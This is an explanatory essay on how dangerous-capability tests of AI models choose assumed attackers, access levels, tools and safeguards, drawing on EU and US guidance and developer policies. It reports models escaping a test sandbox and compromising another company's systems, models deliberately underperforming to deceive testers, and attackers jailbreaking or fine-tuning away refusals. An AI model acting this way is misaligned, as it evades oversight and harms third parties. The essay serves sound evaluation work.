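# Choosing the users and deployment settings that dangerous-capability tests of AI models should assume

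## What must be decided about users and settings before a dangerous-capability test?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or models that carry out AI research with little supervision. Developers run them before releasing a model and sometimes during training. Several of the largest developers have published policies, called safety frameworks, that name in advance the capabilities they would not tolerate in a model without adequate safeguards. The developer uses the test results to judge whether a new model has one of those capabilities, and therefore whether to release it, restrict it or test it further.

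A dangerous-capability test score means little until the tester has decided who is assumed to be using the model, and how. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses on what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish. An explanation of uranium enrichment does almost nothing for a person with no centrifuges, but it may help a state that already has engineers and a civilian nuclear industry. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft for public comment, likewise treats misuse risk as depending partly on attackers' motives, resources and constraints, on how companies build models into applications, and on society's defences.

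*Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes most safety evaluations as tests of isolated prompts and responses that ignore the interface, the deployment context and the person asking. Even when a test doesn't specify a user, its design implies one. For example, a test with a single question, a single answer and no tools implies a user who asks once and then works alone. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that capability evaluations never give context-free measurements, because the available tools, the participants' familiarity with AI and the time allowed all affect the result.

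A framework meant to measure potential rather than actual harm must still specify an adversary. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance an adversary along a path to misuse. It assumes an adversary with general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field, who has repeated access to a commercial model but no laboratory. The same answers from the model would mean something different if the adversary were a trained virologist with a laboratory.

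### The four choices

A tester has to decide who uses the model, through what access, with which tools and behind which safeguards.

The assumed user has a level of skill, some money and time, an aim, and perhaps colleagues. Most people who use a released product are harmless, so a test for severe harm usually assumes a threat actor, a person or group that might use the model to cause such harm. Access level is what that person or group can do with the model, from chatting in an app, to sending requests by program over an API (application programming interface), to downloading the model's trained parameters and altering them. Tools include web search, a code interpreter, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work through a long task in many steps. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help: filters on inputs and outputs, checks on who holds an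 account, and refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

A tester cannot set these four independently. Zhang points out that someone who downloads a model can connect any tool to it, switch off outside monitoring and train away the refusals. A test that assumes a downloaded model with intact safeguards therefore describes only the users who leave those safeguards in place.

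### What a model can do at all, and what it can do in a setting

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) defines terms that help distinguish a model's abilities from what a given product lets it do. Affordances are the resources and opportunities in a system's environment that allow it to affect the world, such as an internet connection. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do under any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities include these plus whatever it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position.

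A model that can browse the web keeps that ability in the absolute sense on a machine with no internet connection, but loses it in the contextual sense. In the paper's example of a reachable capability, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, might fail to add two six-digit numbers itself but still get the sum by browsing to an online calculator.

A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, gained internet access and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS treats the episode as dangerous capability and loss of control occurring together. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, internet access was outside the context the testers had set up for the models but within the models' reach.

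Every test uses a particular set of tools and prompts and a limited amount of effort, so no test measures absolute capability directly. Success proves that the model has the ability, but a model that fails might still succeed with other tools, other prompts or more effort.

Access, tools and safeguards all count as affordances, and a developer controls them through its deployment decisions. Users are harder to fit into this scheme. Sharkey and colleagues consider how many people a system reaches, but users' skill also matters because a person can supply what the system lacks. For example, a programmer can run code by hand when the chat window cannot run it.

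The same paper distinguishes a model from an AI system, which includes the model, its standing instructions and any databases it consults. A model with no hacking ability may show some once its instructions include the documentation for a hacking program. The subject of a test is therefore often the system, and two products built on the same model may need separate tests.

### Elicitation, uplift and marginal risk

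Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. How much is enough depends on the assumed user. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to push performance as high as they can and, if a real attacker could invest more than they did, to allow for the difference when they interpret the result. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, bases the standard on what relevant adversaries would realistically achieve given their resources and alternatives. The two standards are much the same when the assumed user is a well-funded state programme, but a maximal result overstates what a lone novice would achieve.

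Testers must also decide how many attempts to assume an attacker can make. They can count a task as solved if any of five tries succeeds, or any of a hundred. Zhang notes that the choice should reflect how much time and money the attacker can keep spending.

A model that refuses to answer can look like one that is unable to, so developers keep a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, for measuring what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "low-refusal models" and justifies them on the grounds that even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with jailbreaks (prompts worded to defeat safeguards) or basic fine-tuning (a short round of extra training).

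Uplift is how much better a person does a task with the model than with the resources already available. Testers usually measure it by giving one group the model and a control group only conventional resources. Uplift depends on the task as well as the model. CSIS reports one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage procedure.

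The word "uplift" has no settled meaning in the field. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects different uses of it. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute had in mind bad actors doing harmful tasks. OpenAI has applied the word to improvement from one version of a model to the next, which involves no user at all. The guidelines also advise readers to treat a single trial as evidence about one specific combination of people, task and AI. This limit is sensible, but headlines about uplift seldom observe it.

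Marginal, absolute and residual risk require different tests. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing tools already make possible. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from absolute risk, the direct risk from the system, and residual risk, the increase that remains assuming nobody gets past the safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests estimating marginal risk by combining uplift with the number of potential attackers, the likelihood that they pursue harm and their chance of success in real conditions. The baseline also depends on the attacker, because experts and novices start with different knowledge and resources. Testers who assume different baselines will therefore report different marginal risks for the same model.

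### Three types of assessment and their assumed users

The forum describes three common types of assessment, which differ in cost and in how they represent the user.

A relative capability assessment compares the new model's scores with those of a model the developer has already evaluated. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe enough to release, the developer infers that it is acceptable too. The test involves no user, but the comparison assumes that the new model's users, access and tools will resemble those that made the older model acceptable. If the older model was safe because of particular safeguards, the forum requires similar ones on the new model. These assessments consist mostly of automated benchmarks and take days, and developers often find them sufficient for models below the frontier.

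A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific ability that domain experts think would-be attackers lack. If the experts believe that novices fail at biological weapons because they lack laboratory skill, the test measures whether the model can make up for that lack. The user is only described in this kind of test, but the choice of bottleneck depends on the description, since a working virologist already has laboratory skill. Developers commonly use expert performance as the threshold and treat the barrier as intact as long as a novice using the model performs well below it. The forum concedes that this assumes risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. It also warns that experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, that a tool released next year may let the model pass a test it fails today, and that an attacker may combine two models that each fail alone.

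In a threat simulation assessment, novices work through a safe version of a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success. The testers don't have to guess which skill is the bottleneck, but they still have to guess which people resemble attackers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they must assume which characteristics matter, and that nobody yet fully understands how uplift depends on those characteristics.

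The setting of a simulation is also artificial. Organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which real attackers would have to find for themselves, so the test is easier than a real attack in these respects. Even so, a failure to find uplift calls for caution, because a larger sample or a slightly different scenario might have revealed some. The forum still regards simulation as the most direct measure of risk widely available, and suggests that developers run such studies periodically instead of for every model.

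### From a decision to a test

Gekker and colleagues at Pattern Labs, who take their examples from cybersecurity, set out four steps for making these assumptions. The tester first identifies the decision that the result will inform, then describes the threats relevant to that decision, then works out which capabilities would make a critical difference to the attacker, and finally sets the level at which each capability becomes dangerous. In the example they follow through all four steps, a decision maker must choose whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and worries that it might enable software developers with no cybersecurity expertise to attack critical infrastructure.

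The decision maker first settles how the result will be used. In the example, experts will analyse the result and then decide, and they care only about the coming year and their own jurisdiction. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, they don't need a nuclear scenario.

The second step is to specify who the attacker is. "Software developers without security expertise" could mean anyone who programs, or only people who know the target. The paper chooses insiders, meaning developers employed at the targeted infrastructure, and keeps every type of infrastructure in scope. A decision maker can also exclude a group of users from the test at this step, but the exclusion needs its own justification.

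At the third step, the insider assumption largely determines which kinds of help count as critical. These attackers can already program, so help with ordinary programming is not critical. They know the plant and would probably act from inside its network, so help with scouting the target from outside is not critical either. They lack the ability to attack, which the authors narrow to lateral movement. This means getting from one machine on a network to other, more important ones while keeping the ability to run malicious code.

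They propose a threshold of the system being able, 10% of the time, to generate code that moves through the network and causes damage, such as wiping the server it runs on. The tester can run this test against the security products that the jurisdiction's infrastructure must use. They consider a threshold good if it is convenient to measure, corresponds closely to the threat, and leaves experts little to argue about after the test.

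If the real attacker is an outsider, that person must scout the target and get into the network. The test has measured neither step, so a low score gives no assurance about that attacker. The procedure cannot prevent a wrong assumption about the attacker, but it puts the assumption in writing so that a reviewer can challenge it. The paper presents the procedure as practitioners' advice that still needs experimental validation.

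The four steps also cover the user in more detail than the other choices. The tester considers tools and safeguards when building the test. For instance, Gekker and colleagues consider it a pitfall to test a model without internet access when real attackers have it.

### One model in three settings

A developer might have three plans for a single coding model. A school-software company will put it in a tutoring app with no tools. Programmers will use it through an API that can execute code. The developer may also let anyone download it.

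| | Tutoring app | API with code execution | Download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Mostly students, plus anyone who gets an account | Programmers and companies, including attackers who can program | Anyone with suitable hardware, unknown to the developer |
| Access | Chat, under the app's standing instructions | Requests by program, under the user's own instructions | Full control of the parameters, including further training |
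| Tools | None | A code interpreter and any scaffolding the user builds | Whatever the user connects |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, filters, account checks, a narrow purpose | Refusal training, filters, monitoring, power to cut off access | Refusal training, until the user removes it |

Take the insider at the infrastructure company again, and give this person each version in turn.

In the tutoring app the model can only write text, so the insider has to copy the code out, run it, and bring the error messages back. The result depends heavily on the skill of the person in the test, because a programmer can do this and a twelve-year-old mostly cannot. A suitable test would have people who can program but know nothing about security use the app as students see it, with common jailbreaks allowed and a realistic time limit.

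Through the API, the model can write code, run it, read the error and try again. This leaves less work for the user, so a less skilled insider might get as far as a more skilled one did with the app. The test therefore needs scaffolding and many attempts. If the code interpreter can reach the internet, the model can do even more. The developer can still watch for misuse and close an account, so it makes sense to test the model both with and without its safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests doing both, and also testing the model inside the finished product.

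The download changes the most, because the insider can train the refusals away and then train the model further on attack code. Sharkey and colleagues hold that added affordances leave a model's absolute capabilities constant, while training can raise them. Testing the model as released is therefore not enough, and a fine-tuned helpful-only version comes closer to what a determined attacker would have. The developer also cannot recall a downloaded model, so the test has to allow for tools and techniques that do not exist yet.

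A reassuring result from the tutoring app therefore supports no conclusion about the download. The reverse inference is stronger, because if skilled testers with good tools, extra training and no safeguards in their way cannot get the model to attack a network, students with a chat window are unlikely to manage it. That inference could fail if the school-software company loaded a manual for hacking tools into the app for a security course, giving the system material that the earlier testers never had. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any decision that expands a system's affordances. Under that rule, adding the manual would prompt a new test, and so would switching on code execution in the app, even though the model's parameters would not change.

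## When may a foreseeable high-risk use be left out of the test?

A developer has to leave most combinations of user and setting untested, and one of those may later cause harm. The tutoring app, the API and the download could each be paired with dozens of tools, and with users ranging from a student to a state weapons programme.

A workable rule is that a test should assume any foreseeable high-risk use unless that use is improbable. "High-risk" here means that the outcome could be severe, however likely it is. The rule combines parts of product-safety standards, EU rules and research on AI evaluation. These sources differ on how improbable a use must be to be left out and on who has to show that it is improbable.

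Two research papers discuss where to start testing, but neither settles when an evaluator may stop. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) notes that a general-purpose system has no settled set of users or applications. It describes evaluators defining hypothetical applications and, as a precaution, perhaps beginning with high-risk ones. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) suggests focusing on the highest-risk deployment contexts, such as medicine, law, education and finance, in the hope that systems proven there will be safer for everyone. The papers' examples also involve a different kind of risk, because in medicine or finance the ordinary user is often the one in danger, whereas a dangerous-capability test is mostly about a rare user who endangers others.

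### Foreseeable misuse in product safety

Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The definition covers deliberate and accidental misuse by both lay and professional users. For example, if a manufacturer knows that clinics short of money clean and reuse its single-use catheters, its risk analysis has to include reuse, even though the label forbids it.

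By the same reasoning, an AI developer cannot leave weapons research out of its tests just because its terms of service prohibit it. The prohibition may make that use rarer, and the developer can take that into account if it has evidence of the effect. ISO 14971 also lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable, but the manufacturer must set its criteria in advance and record them.

The EU AI Act adopted the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3(13) defines it as use of an AI system that departs from its intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The reference to other systems matters for software agents, because the "user" who misuses a system may be another program.

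The definition applies to AI systems, not models, because it depends on an intended purpose. A tutoring app has an intended purpose, but the model underneath may also write code, summarise contracts and answer chemistry questions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that such models can end up in domains their developers never expressly considered. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the Act instead uses systemic risk, which Article 3(65) defines partly by a model's actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer therefore has to foresee effects without a stated purpose to judge misuse against.

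The analogy with medical devices is weaker for deliberate attacks. Readily predictable behaviour usually means common behaviour, and hardly any users will try to make a nerve agent. But among hundreds of millions of users, it may be quite predictable that somebody will try. Foreseeability therefore has to be judged across the whole user population, so the number of dangerous users matters.

### What the EU code requires of a test

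The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a more specific rule. Independent experts drafted the code to help developers comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but developers who don't sign must show compliance by other means. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test against foreseeable harms.

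Appendix 3.2 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the English text, requires state-of-the-art elicitation techniques that reduce the risk that testers miss an ability and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by underperforming on purpose. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario. If the scenario involves a group that can fine-tune the model, ordinary prompting is not enough.

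Testers must also match the expected use context, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools. The developer works out that context from the integrations into AI systems that it or others have planned or considered for the model. It also considers integrations already in use for similar models, if it knows of them and "cannot exclude" a similar use of its own model.

The second source is broad. The chapter defines a similar model as one that the developer assumes, from the information it has, to have materially similar capabilities, tendencies and affordances, which can include a competitor's model. If programmers run the competitor's model inside an agent that edits files and executes commands overnight, a developer that plans to offer only a chat window may still have to test its own model in equivalent scaffolding.

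The tutoring app's developer might be able to justify leaving a high-risk use out of the test. Suppose it supplies the model to one school-software company, offers no API, and runs the model on servers that accept requests only from the app, which has no code interpreter. The developer could then argue that nobody will run the model as an overnight coding agent, though it would still have to consider someone who automates the app's chat window or copies code out by hand. A contract that merely forbade other uses would be weaker evidence, for the same reason as the label on the catheter. The argument fails once the developer opens an API, and if people can download the model, the developer can rule out almost no integration.

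The appendix's condition that the developer must know of the integration is weak, because a developer that never looks at how people use rival models will know of few integrations. The chapter partly addresses this elsewhere by requiring developers to monitor use after release and to gather information that does not depend on their own model. Suggested methods for gathering that information include market analyses and the study of historical incidents.

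"Cannot exclude" is also stricter than "improbable". Read literally, it would keep a one-in-a-billion use in the test, because nobody can exclude such a use with certainty. The code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, suggest a less strict reading. Under recital (c), scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and recital (b) limits the inquiry to what is reasonably foreseeable. Reading "cannot exclude" as "cannot show to be improbable" fits these recitals, but this is an interpretation of the appendix.

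Recital (b) also extends the assessment to the system architecture, the other software that someone may integrate the model into, and the computing resources available when the model runs. A test that gives the model one minute to work on a problem may therefore miss what a user could get by paying for ten hours.

Under recital (g), developers should extrapolate current adoption rates and research trends when they identify risks. This follows from the precautionary principle, which the recital invokes particularly where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. Suppose 2% of a developer's customers connected the previous model to laboratory software last year and 8% do so now. Under the recital, the developer should plan for further growth instead of treating 8% as permanent, and it should not omit the use merely because the data are thin. Under the code, developers reviewing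 their safety frameworks should consider expected use over the next 12 months, so the forecast should cover at least that period.

Developers still have considerable discretion before they reach Appendix 3.2, because it covers misuse actors "relevant" to a risk scenario and developers write the scenarios themselves. The code requires only that the number and detail of the scenarios be appropriate. A developer could leave out a trained insider by never writing a scenario that contains one. However, it cannot leave out the four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

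### Assuming that the misuse happens

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by contrast, Shevlane and colleagues would, as a rule of thumb, treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment (the model itself acting against its developers' intentions). Because the rule assumes misuse, the evaluator doesn't consider how likely it is.

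This helps when nobody can forecast how a model will be used. Shevlane and colleagues think it is impossible to fully anticipate, before deployment, how a model will interact with a complex environment. They also criticise governance that looks only at the field where a model is applied, because a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in a field that seems harmless. Under their heuristic, a tutoring model that could guide someone through a biological attack would count as highly dangerous even if all its intended users were schoolchildren.

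The paper leaves probability to a later stage, a proposed deployment risk assessment that reviews whether the model is safe to release and with which guardrails. A model labelled highly dangerous could in principle be released to a small group of vetted researchers, so the label means the model needs strong controls but does not determine whether it is released.

The heuristic cannot replace the choice of a user, however, because whether a capability is "sufficient" depends on who has it. Appendix 3.2 is more useful here because it ties the test to particular actors and tools. A developer could use the heuristic to decide which models need close attention and the appendix to set the test conditions.

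The heuristic also covers harm that involves no outside user. The paper suggests that a highly capable model could require a dangerous-capability evaluation even before internal deployment, notably as a coding assistant for AI researchers. A developer that tests only for use by customers would leave out its own staff and the machines they work on.

### Who has to show that a use is improbable?

When there is little evidence about how likely a use is, as is usually the case before a release, the burden of proof determines whether the test covers it. The use is left out if critics must show that it is likely, but stays in if the developer must show that it is improbable.

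The EU code puts most of the burden on the developer. Under Recital (a), developers are expected to use state-of-the-art measures in many cases, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with less advanced ones. They may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, and the chapter requires them to justify that judgement in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the tutoring app, the developer might write that leaving out coding agents is justified only while the app has no code interpreter and the servers refuse other connections.

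GovAI, a research organisation, made a similar recommendation to the U.S. AI Safety Institute: developers of the most capable models should prepare a safety case before deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is sufficiently safe in a specific deployment context. If it omits a use, the gap is visible and the developer has to explain it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) sets a high standard for the explanation. It proposes exempting a model from additional deployment restrictions under frontier AI regulation only if assessments find severe risk "incredibly unlikely", even after allowing for substantial enhancements made after release.

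Other guidance gives developers more discretion. The U.S. AI Safety Institute offers its practices as voluntary examples, which organisations can follow in whatever way they judge appropriate and proportionate to the risk. CSIS wants evaluations to assess how a model's performance changes a credible threat pathway, which implies that someone must first show the pathway is credible.

One argument for making critics justify including a use in the test is that a developer cannot disprove every story somebody invents. The argument for making the developer justify leaving it out is that the developer knows the model best, controls how others first get access to it, and profits from the release, while strangers would bear most of the harm. Omitting a necessary test is also the worse mistake, because it could contribute to deaths, while an unnecessary test costs money and perhaps delays the release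 by some weeks.

The two demands are compatible if they apply in sequence. Whoever proposes a use should first describe an attacker, a route to harm and the help the model might give. A vague warning about "terrorists" would not oblige the developer to do anything. Given a plausible description, the developer should either test the use or explain with evidence why it is improbable. The developer must also describe the obvious cases itself, since outsiders may not know what the model can do.

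### How improbable is improbable enough?

"Improbable" has no fixed value, because the acceptable probability depends on the size of the harm. Suppose a developer is willing to accept one expected death a year from a use that it leaves out of testing. Expected deaths are the probability of the harm in a year multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause. The developer may therefore omit the use only if

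probability per year < tolerated expected deaths per year ÷ deaths if the harm occurs.

An attack that would kill 10,000 people can be left out of the test only if its probability is below 1 in 10,000 a year. For an attack that would kill a million, the probability must be below 1 in a million a year. An attack that would kill ten can be left out at any probability below 1 in 10 a year, though few people would call a chance just under 1 in 10 improbable.

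The probability in this calculation is the chance that somebody attempts the attack through the omitted use and succeeds. The evaluation would measure whether attempts succeed with the model's help, so it is circular for a developer to skip the test by assuming that an attempt would probably fail. Before any testing, the cautious assumption is that an attempt would succeed, so the use may be left out only if the chance of an attempt is below 1 in 10,000 a year.

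A developer can leave out a rare use if earlier tests give good evidence that attempts are unlikely enough to succeed. If the developer tolerates less than one success in 10,000 years and expects one serious attempt in a hundred years, the chance of success per attempt must be below 1 in 100. Results from an earlier test that covered the same use might support that figure if the tested model was more capable and had better tools and more skilled users.

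The risks from omitted uses also add up. If a developer leaves out twenty uses, each just under the limit, it accepts almost twenty expected deaths a year. To keep the total at one, it would have to divide the tolerance among the twenty uses. With equal shares, the limit for an attack with 10,000 victims falls to a 1 in 200,000 chance a year. The EU code similarly requires signatories to find both each identified systemic risk and the overall systemic risk acceptable.

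A yearly probability below 1 in 10,000 is hard to establish from experience. If an event has not happened in *n* years of observation, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that its yearly probability is below about 3/*n*, so reaching 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 uneventful years. A hundred comparable models in use for three years each would provide 300 model-years, enough to show a probability below about 1 in 100, and that assumes their records are independent. A clean record therefore cannot justify leaving out a catastrophic use. The developer needs an argument about the mechanism, for example that the model cannot receive the input the attack requires.

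The argument itself may also be wrong. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year and a developer estimates the probability at 1 in a million, but admits a 10% chance that it has misunderstood the threat and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The average of the two figures, weighted by confidence, is slightly above the limit, almost entirely because of the chance of error.

The EU chapter requires a safety margin for problems of this kind. The margin must account for possible improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to show the model's full ability, and safeguards that attackers may get around. The chapter gives no number for the margin. If the developer chose a factor of ten, the limit for a single attack with 10,000 victims would fall to 1 in 100,000 a year.

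The tolerance of one expected death a year is an illustration, and the EU code doesn't set a tolerance. Its signatories define their own criteria for acceptable risk and may express estimates in words, such as "unlikely" combined with "high" impact. Two developers could then both write "unlikely" when one means 1 in 20 and the other 1 in 20,000. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked for more transparency on this point and urged the U.S. AI Safety Institute to give clearer guidance on how developers calculate reasonable risk tolerances, given the large uncertainties about risks, benefits and mitigations (CDT, 2024).

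Expected deaths are also a contestable measure, because the formula counts a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths the same as one certain death. Many people would accept much less risk of a catastrophe that overwhelms hospitals or governments, and anyone who gives extra weight to catastrophes should lower the limit further. The calculation is most useful for exposing disagreement, because a developer must state a probability, a harm and a tolerance separately.

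### The dispute over proportionality

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published its first draft of guidance on misuse risk in July 2024. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on it, according to NIST, the U.S. standards agency that housed the institute. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, reported that NIST adopted many of the group's recommendations in the second draft, published in January 2025. The dispute over such guidance concerns four objections to assuming high-risk uses by default, and the second draft partly accepts several of them.

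One objection is that the rule exaggerates risk. A tester may assume a skilled attacker, excellent elicitation, safeguards that fail and a defender who notices nothing. If each assumption holds in one case in ten, independently of the others, all four hold together in one case in 10,000. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that low-cost early benchmarks may suggest a dangerous capability that more rigorous and realistic tests do not confirm. It also points out that harm often requires physical infrastructure and distribution, so a model helps with only part of the process.

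These are good reasons not to treat a result obtained under pessimistic assumptions as a forecast. It works better as a screen. If the model fails even with every advantage, the developer can rule out many scenarios in which it would have fewer. If it succeeds, the next step is a more realistic test of the same use that includes the obstacles the first test removed. The objection therefore supports better follow-up testing more than leaving the use out. It does apply to a regulator or developer who restricts a useful model based on the screening result alone.

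Cost is a more practical difficulty. The EU chapter calls for qualified teams, adequate computing budgets and enough time, and says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to reflect real conditions of use as far as practical and to weigh thoroughness against cost. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, and leaves open whether versions of evaluations that need less computing power count as good practice.

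Testing in tiers answers much of this objection. To keep testing proportionate, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends rigorous and costly evaluations only for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk domains. The capability threshold matters more, because relying on intended use alone would let developers leave out a foreseeable use by saying they didn't intend it, an excuse that isn't accepted in product safety. The EU code also lets developers reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate and run lighter tests at chosen points in a model's life.

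The cost of a test may also justify postponing it if the developer can reverse the deployment. The Frontier Model Forum lists reversibility among the considerations that affect when assessments are needed. A developer could open an API to a hundred known customers while it finishes testing a use they are very unlikely to attempt, because it can later withdraw their access. It could not do this with a downloadable model, because users would keep their copies.

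Another complaint is that general rules treat different models alike. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked the institute to distinguish predictable risks, such as those from drug development, from context-dependent risks, such as those from chatbots. This distinction helps developers allocate effort. The developer of a drug-design model can identify toxic compounds as its main hazard in advance and spend less effort on phishing emails. Gekker and colleagues reach a similar result by deriving each test from a particular decision and threat.

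But the distinction helps developers of general chatbots less. If the risk depends on a context they can't foresee, they have little basis for calling a dangerous context improbable. A developer can narrow the context through its own decisions, as in the tutoring example, and then test for the narrower one. But it shouldn't test only for a narrow context while selling access for every purpose.

The objection that developers ignore existing tools is the strongest of the four. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accepts it in its second draft, which covers only marginal risk and notes that existing tools may be more useful to bad actors. In the example above, suppose the yearly probability of an attack with 10,000 victims is 1 in 1,000 without the model and rises by 1 in 20,000 with it. The total risk is far above the tolerance, but the model adds only half an expected death a year, so a developer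 who counts only marginal risk could leave the use out of the test.

It would need evidence for both figures, for each type of attacker. The choice of baseline also creates a problem when the existing tools include last year's AI models. Suppose ten successive releases each raise the yearly probability by 1 in 20,000. Each developer can correctly report that its model adds half an expected death a year, but together the releases add 1 in 2,000, or five expected deaths a year. No single comparison with the previous model would reveal that total.

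A baseline without AI shows how much risk has built up over successive models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) follows earlier work by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues in recommending that developers establish, for different populations or domains, the risk without frontier models. A developer can report the increase over that baseline alongside the increase over current tools. If the increase over current tools is below the tolerance but the increase over the baseline without AI is not, the use is still a candidate for testing, because small increases from successive models may add up to an unacceptable total.

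## Which kinds of users and attackers do developers assume?

A developer that keeps a high-risk use in its tests has to describe who would attempt it. Practice 1.2 of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance recommends writing a threat profile with four parts: the threat actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the relevance of the model's abilities to each task, and the harm itself. The second draft of the guidance seems to be the latest version. Werner (2024), in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, still listed it as current in a March 2026 update.

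### Building a threat profile

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants developers to write these profiles before they train the model, based on the abilities they expect it to have. It also wants them to draw on real data, case studies or expert opinion, explain why they think the profiles cover enough, and add to them as researchers find new kinds of misuse.

A developer that expects its next model to write good code and convincing prose might profile a gang of five criminals who want to extort money from a hospital. They have to choose a hospital, send its staff an email that gets somebody to open a file, move through the network, lock the patient records and collect the payment. The developer then marks the tasks where the model would make a difference. Emails written for a particular target may succeed more often than generic ones but take longer to write, so a model that produces them in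 seconds saves the gang a lot of work. The model helps little with collecting the payment if the gang already has a way to do that. The harm in this profile is lost money, cancelled operations and possibly deaths.

If the attacker is a hostile state, the same coding ability belongs in a different profile. The state's hackers can already write the emails and get into the network. They may want to stay hidden there for a year, so a model might help them most by finding a software flaw that nobody else knows about. The institute therefore expects a single capability to appear in several profiles.

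The profile also affects how the developer interprets a test score. An attacker trying inputs on a poorly protected website can let the model fail hundreds of times, so a success rate of 5% would be alarming. An attack on a closely monitored target may have to work on the first attempt, so the same rate would be much less worrying.

For biological and chemical weapons, the institute separates states, which often have expert scientists and specialised facilities, from other actors. It suggests three profiles for these other actors: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with a PhD or similar experience, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. They face technical barriers, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and operational ones, such as getting hold of materials. The institute expects models to help more easily with the technical barriers. If so,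 a funded group without a scientist would gain more from a model than a scientist who cannot get the materials.

Detailed profiles take work, and the institute considers them necessary mainly when a model may let malicious actors do more than they already can. For other models, it thinks a comparison with a model already in use is typically enough.

### What the developers' policies describe

Zhang copied every description of an attacker from the safety policies of twelve developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026. These are the main descriptions, shortened.

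| Developer | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background; non-state actors; an expert | Actors working alone; professional hackers |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree; for novel weapons, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | No attacker described |
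| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
| Meta | Actors of low, moderate and high skill, alone or in groups, some with extensive resources | Human expert teams, as a yardstick for time and cost |
| Microsoft | Medium-skilled actors with a science education; experts with a PhD | Actors from low skill up to well-resourced experts |
| Amazon | A person who is not an expert in the subject | A person with an undergraduate's grasp of cyberattacks |
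| Magic | A malicious non-expert or expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia | No attacker described | No attacker described |

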